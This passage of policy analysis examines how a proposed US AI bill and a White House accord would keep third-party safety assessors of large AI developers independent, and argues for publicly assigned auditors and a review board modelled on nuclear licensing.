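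The bill includes several rules meant to keep auditors and assessors independent. For large developers' yearly compliance audits, it bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on the result. For the deeper assessments of the very largest developers, it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary but requires an assessor to prove its independence from the AI industry. GAO would report every year on whether the assessors were independent. Assessors would also have good reason to report faults, because an assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix.

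Another clause, however, would bar lawsuits against a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Assessors might be unable to buy insurance without such protection. But their main reason to be careful would then be the risk of losing their licence, which would depend largely on whether an official was willing to revoke it.

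Under the bill, assessors also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's test for "acceptable" risk mitigation. A private company should not make that judgement. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but how many lives to risk for a given benefit is a political question. An AI law could divide the work as nuclear licensing does, with assessors reporting the risk and a public official deciding whether it is acceptable.

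The White House accord gives developers even more control than the July bill. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

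A public body could assign the assessors instead. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help to fund them from industry fees and match them with developers. This would address the root of the problem by no longer letting developers choose their own assessors. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so a developer could perhaps stay out. Congress would do better to make the scheme compulsory for the largest companies.

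A board could then assign the assessors, read their drafts, question their methods and order a second assessment when a result looked doubtful, much as the ACRS checks the work of the NRC's staff. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. Hatz reports that Manheim, Stein and their respective co-authors favour a similar mix, with private auditors checking governance and security under public oversight, and a public body taking a direct part in the tests of models that matter most for safety.
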